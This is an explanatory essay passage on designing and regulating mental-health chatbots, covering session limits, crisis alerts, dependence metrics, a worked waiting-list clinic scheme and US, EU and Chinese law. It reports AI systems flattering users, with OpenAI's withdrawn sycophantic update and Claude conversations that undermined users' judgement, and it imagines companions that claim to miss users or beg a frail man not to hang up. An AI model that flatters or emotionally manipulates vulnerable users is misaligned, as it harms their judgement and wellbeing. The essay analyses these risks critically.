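A chatbot can cut people off after a set time, suggest a break, or stop inviting another message. OpenAI has added gentle reminders to take breaks during long sessions. A hard time limit would do more to prevent four-hour conversations, but it might cut off someone in danger, and the 2025 Model Spec says that a model discussing mental health "should never change or quit the conversation". That rule is good for a suicidal user but bad for someone asking for the fourth time in one night whether her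 heart is all right.

Heavy use alone is a sign of neither success nor harm, so limits should depend on what the person is doing rather than on minutes spent. Once a patient has settled on Thursday's exercise, for example, the chatbot can say that this is enough for today, without adding a question. It should remind her to return only for a task she has agreed to, at a time she has chosen. A message saying the chatbot has missed her would be false and manipulative. Signs of failure include patients asking the same question several times a night or writing only when the app keeps reminding them.

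For emergencies, the cheapest option is to display a crisis number. A clinic can also have software alert staff, or have staff read every conversation, as Therabot's team did. Therabot's record suggests that such emergencies are not rare. Many people confide in a chatbot because no human is listening, so a clinic that reads conversations must tell them and accept that some will say less.

Users of general-purpose chatbots may expect more help in a crisis than they get. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company sends conversations about plans to harm others to human reviewers, who can refer an imminent threat to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. That is defensible, but a suicidal user would be mistaken to assume that somebody will come. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*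 (2026) describes later work on detecting risk that builds over time. Better detection helps only if a person or service responds, so a clinic should record how long each patient waits between an alert and a call, and check for alerts that nobody opened.

### What the company counts, and how the service closes

Companies can judge a chatbot by time spent, users' ratings, or what happens to users afterwards. Ratings can miss harm. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that, in an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, people whose judgement the AI had undermined initially rated those conversations favourably. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* instead rates attachment, reliance and dependency, and users' vulnerability, each on a scale from none to severe. This takes more work than collecting users' ratings, and someone has to check the automated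 scoring.

Developers also need to be able to stop a launch over the problems they measure. Vecchione and colleagues quote OpenAI's admission, in its account of the flattering update it withdrew in April 2025, that it had not treated excessive validation as a "launch-blocking safety concern". They want accountability to begin with the incentives behind a chatbot rather than with its individual replies.

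A clinic has some power here because it writes the contract. It can pay the supplier a flat fee for each patient on the list, whether or not the patient uses the system. That could tempt the supplier to skimp, so part of the payment should depend on answering alerts promptly and following up with patients who stop using it. The clinic should also question any monthly report from the supplier that opens with the number of active users.

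The service will also change or close one day. The findings of Do and colleagues support helping users through the change. A company can give notice, let people take their records, and gradually reduce the conversations. It can also keep an old model running for a while, though the old model will lack any safety improvements in the new one. The ending has gone badly if users start trying to rebuild the chatbot elsewhere.

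### Whether to discourage the bond

These choices may involve less of a trade-off than they seem to, because a chatbot can be warm without claiming anything untrue. It can drop an exercise that hurts, use the patient's own words for her goal, and ask how the bus ride went. Plain disclosure may make people feel less heard, but the evidence that warmth keeps people in treatment is thin. Clare's most enthusiastic early users tended to leave, and the appeal of Kirk's friendlier versions faded.

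Some designers would still rather prevent the bond. *AI craziness mitigation efforts* quotes an instruction telling Claude to be especially careful not to let users develop "emotional attachment to, dependence on, or inappropriate familiarity with Claude". Kirk's results suggest that the average user would lose little. A commenter objects that preventing the bond is hardest on users who have no other relationships. The instruction may also be impossible to enforce while the chatbot stays fluent and always available. Discouraging the bond makes most sense when users don't come for support, as with a bank's chatbot.

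Another approach uses the bond to guide people toward human care. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants its model to have, comes close to this. Under this document, Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. But the approach depends on human care being available. If someone can't afford a therapist and has no friends nearby, repeated advice to talk to people only reminds her of what she lacks.

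A designer can also accept the bond and add safeguards. The constitution's test is whether the person would, on reflection, endorse her reliance. This test respects adults who know what they are doing, but a month with a warm chatbot may change what they endorse. One remedy is for the service to ask a patient on the first day, before any bond exists, what would worry her, and then compare her later behaviour with her answer.

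The bridge is the best choice for people waiting for therapy, because they will later have a therapist. The 88-year-old man may have nobody coming to help him, so a bond with safeguards and a weekly volunteer seems kinder to him than a deliberately cold voice.

### A chatbot for a waiting list

Suppose a clinic has 600 people waiting about 12 weeks for therapy. It offers them a generative chatbot with a few exercises that its clinicians have chosen. The chatbot is meant to help each patient start working on one problem and attend the first appointment. It doesn't diagnose patients or claim to have feelings. It closes two weeks after therapy begins, and patients learn this on the first day.

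| When | What the clinic measures | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 and week 4 | Whether patients know who reads a message sent at night | Any wrong answer | The chatbot corrects it; if more than one patient in ten is wrong, staff rewrite the explanation |
| Every two weeks | PHQ-9, on a plain form | First report of thoughts of self-harm, or any increase | A clinician rings the same day |
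| Every two weeks | PHQ-9 total | Up by 5 points or more | A clinician reviews the patient's place on the list |
| Weeks 4 and 10 | WAI-SR | Task or goal average below 3 | The chatbot reopens the plan; staff read the transcript if nothing changes |
| Weeks 4 and 8 | Five questions on dependence, covering repeated questions, distress when the app is down, contact with others, enjoyment, and looking after the chatbot | Two or more signs | A nurse rings for ten minutes |
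| Every month | Staff posing as patients with bad plans or indirect hints of suicide | Any missed hint, or more than one bad plan in ten unchallenged | The clinic stops enrolling people until the supplier fixes it |

The form arrives only on weekday mornings, so that someone is available to call a patient who reports thoughts of self-harm. If a patient writes about suicide at night, the chatbot immediately gives a crisis line, says the clinic will see the message at nine, and alerts the duty clinician for the morning. A clinic that wants patients to count on more than this has to pay for night staff.

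The cut-offs are starting points for the clinic to adjust. Xu and colleagues used a simpler cut-off, sending information about support services to any student who scored 50 or less on the WHO-5, a well-being scale that runs to 100. Nobody has validated a cut-off for dependence, so the response to a flag must be harmless even when the flag is wrong.

Screening questions for dependence will often flag the wrong people. Suppose 30 of a clinic's 600 patients are dependent on the chatbot, and the questions identify 80% of them but also flag 10% of everyone else. The questions would then correctly flag 24 patients and wrongly flag 57, so about seven in ten of those flagged would not be dependent. Withdrawing the chatbot from all 81 would be cruel and pointless, but phoning them would take about 14 hours, which a clinic can plan for.

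One patient, a 34-year-old teacher, panics on buses. On the first day she sets a goal of riding the number 12 to work, and says she would worry if she stopped ringing her brother. The chatbot suggests standing at the stop for ten minutes. She finds that silly, so they agree that she'll ride one stop with her brother. In the third week she announces that she'll cycle instead. The chatbot answers that cycling is fine but would leave the fear untested, and asks whether she still wants to work towards the goal. She says she does.

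In week 4 she rates the bond at 4.75 and the tasks at 2.5. The average of her scores might look good despite the low task rating. Her scores meet the threshold for the chatbot to ask which exercise seems pointless. She names the breathing exercise, so they drop it and add a second bus stop.

By week 8 she writes at one in the morning most nights to ask whether her racing heart means a heart attack. The chatbot reassures her, and she asks again. She also says she felt lost the evening the app was down. A nurse rings and learns that her doctor checked her heart in the spring and she still talks to her brother. They agree that the chatbot will answer the question once a night and then show her a note in her own words about what the doctor found. If she reports anything new, such as chest pain, it tells her to get urgent medical help.

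When therapy starts in week 12, she edits a one-page summary of what she tried and takes it with her. The chatbot closes two weeks later without saying it will miss her, and she keeps the record.

The clinic should then check whether people who used the chatbot miss their first appointment more often than people who didn't. If they do, some may have recovered and others may have decided they prefer the chatbot. The clinic will have to call them to find out which.

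### What developers promise and test

OpenAI has published the more specific rules on attachment. The 2025 Model Spec forbids any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human relationships, and neither developers nor users can override this rule. Since October 2025, OpenAI has also included emotional reliance in its standard safety tests before a release. It defines the concern as signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations.

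OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed potentially heightened attachment. In a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated judge rated an updated GPT-5 as following the rules on emotional reliance 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o.

The 97% deserves some suspicion. In OpenAI's expert reviews, clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies, so the automated judge had no settled standard to match for about a quarter of them. The tests also measure the model's replies and not their effect on the user, so a model could give approved replies every night to someone who depends on it more each week.

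OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the rules around five values in October 2026. The value most relevant to dependence is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz finds the new document similar in substance to the old one, though he regrets that it drops the passages on kindness and loving humanity. The values are still aims, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself says its working models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

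In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude not to foster engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. The company's tests in *Protecting well being of users* focus instead on suicide and self-harm and on sycophancy. Sycophancy encourages attachment, but a user can end up talking only to the model even when it is frank with her.

### What the law covers

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with disclosure and emergencies, but Illinois regulated who may give therapy. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* describes the state's 2025 law as a ban on chatbots acting as therapists. The law allows licensed professionals to use AI for administrative and supporting work, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. The waiting-list chatbot would probably be illegal there, at least as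 a clinic's therapy service. The law doesn't address attachment to a companion app that never claims to offer therapy.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires a notice that the user isn't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. California requires this notice where a reasonable person might be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, and for users known to be minors it adds a reminder every three hours to take a break. Legislators removed a clause from an earlier version of the California bill that would have addressed attachment directly by banning unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot.

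| Rule | Disclosure that it is an AI | Crisis response | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2025 | Not its subject | Not its subject | No; it limits who may provide therapy |
| New York | Yes, repeated | Yes | No |
| California | Yes, if people might be misled | Yes | Barely, through break reminders for minors |
| EU AI Act | Yes, unless it is obvious | No | Only where manipulation causes significant harm |
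| China, draft of December 2025 | Yes | Yes, including a human taking over | Yes |

The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques, and the exploitation of weaknesses due to age or disability, when they distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban might cover an AI companion that begged a frail man not to hang up, but it almost certainly wouldn't cover one whose ordinary warmth slowly replaced his friends.

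The Chinese draft goes furthest. It would forbid companies to make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a design goal, and would require them to watch for dependence and intervene. Companies would also have to prompt users to pause after two hours and could not imitate an older user's relatives. These rules address the problem that the others miss, but watching for dependence means analysing people's most private conversations, which is a serious drawback in China.

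The US Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. Its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, and by then the agency had authorised no such device. A company can often avoid this regulation by selling its chatbot for "wellness" instead. The clinic can't easily do that if it tells patients that the exercises treat depression, so it should settle with a lawyer whether the regulation applies before writing the first welcome message.
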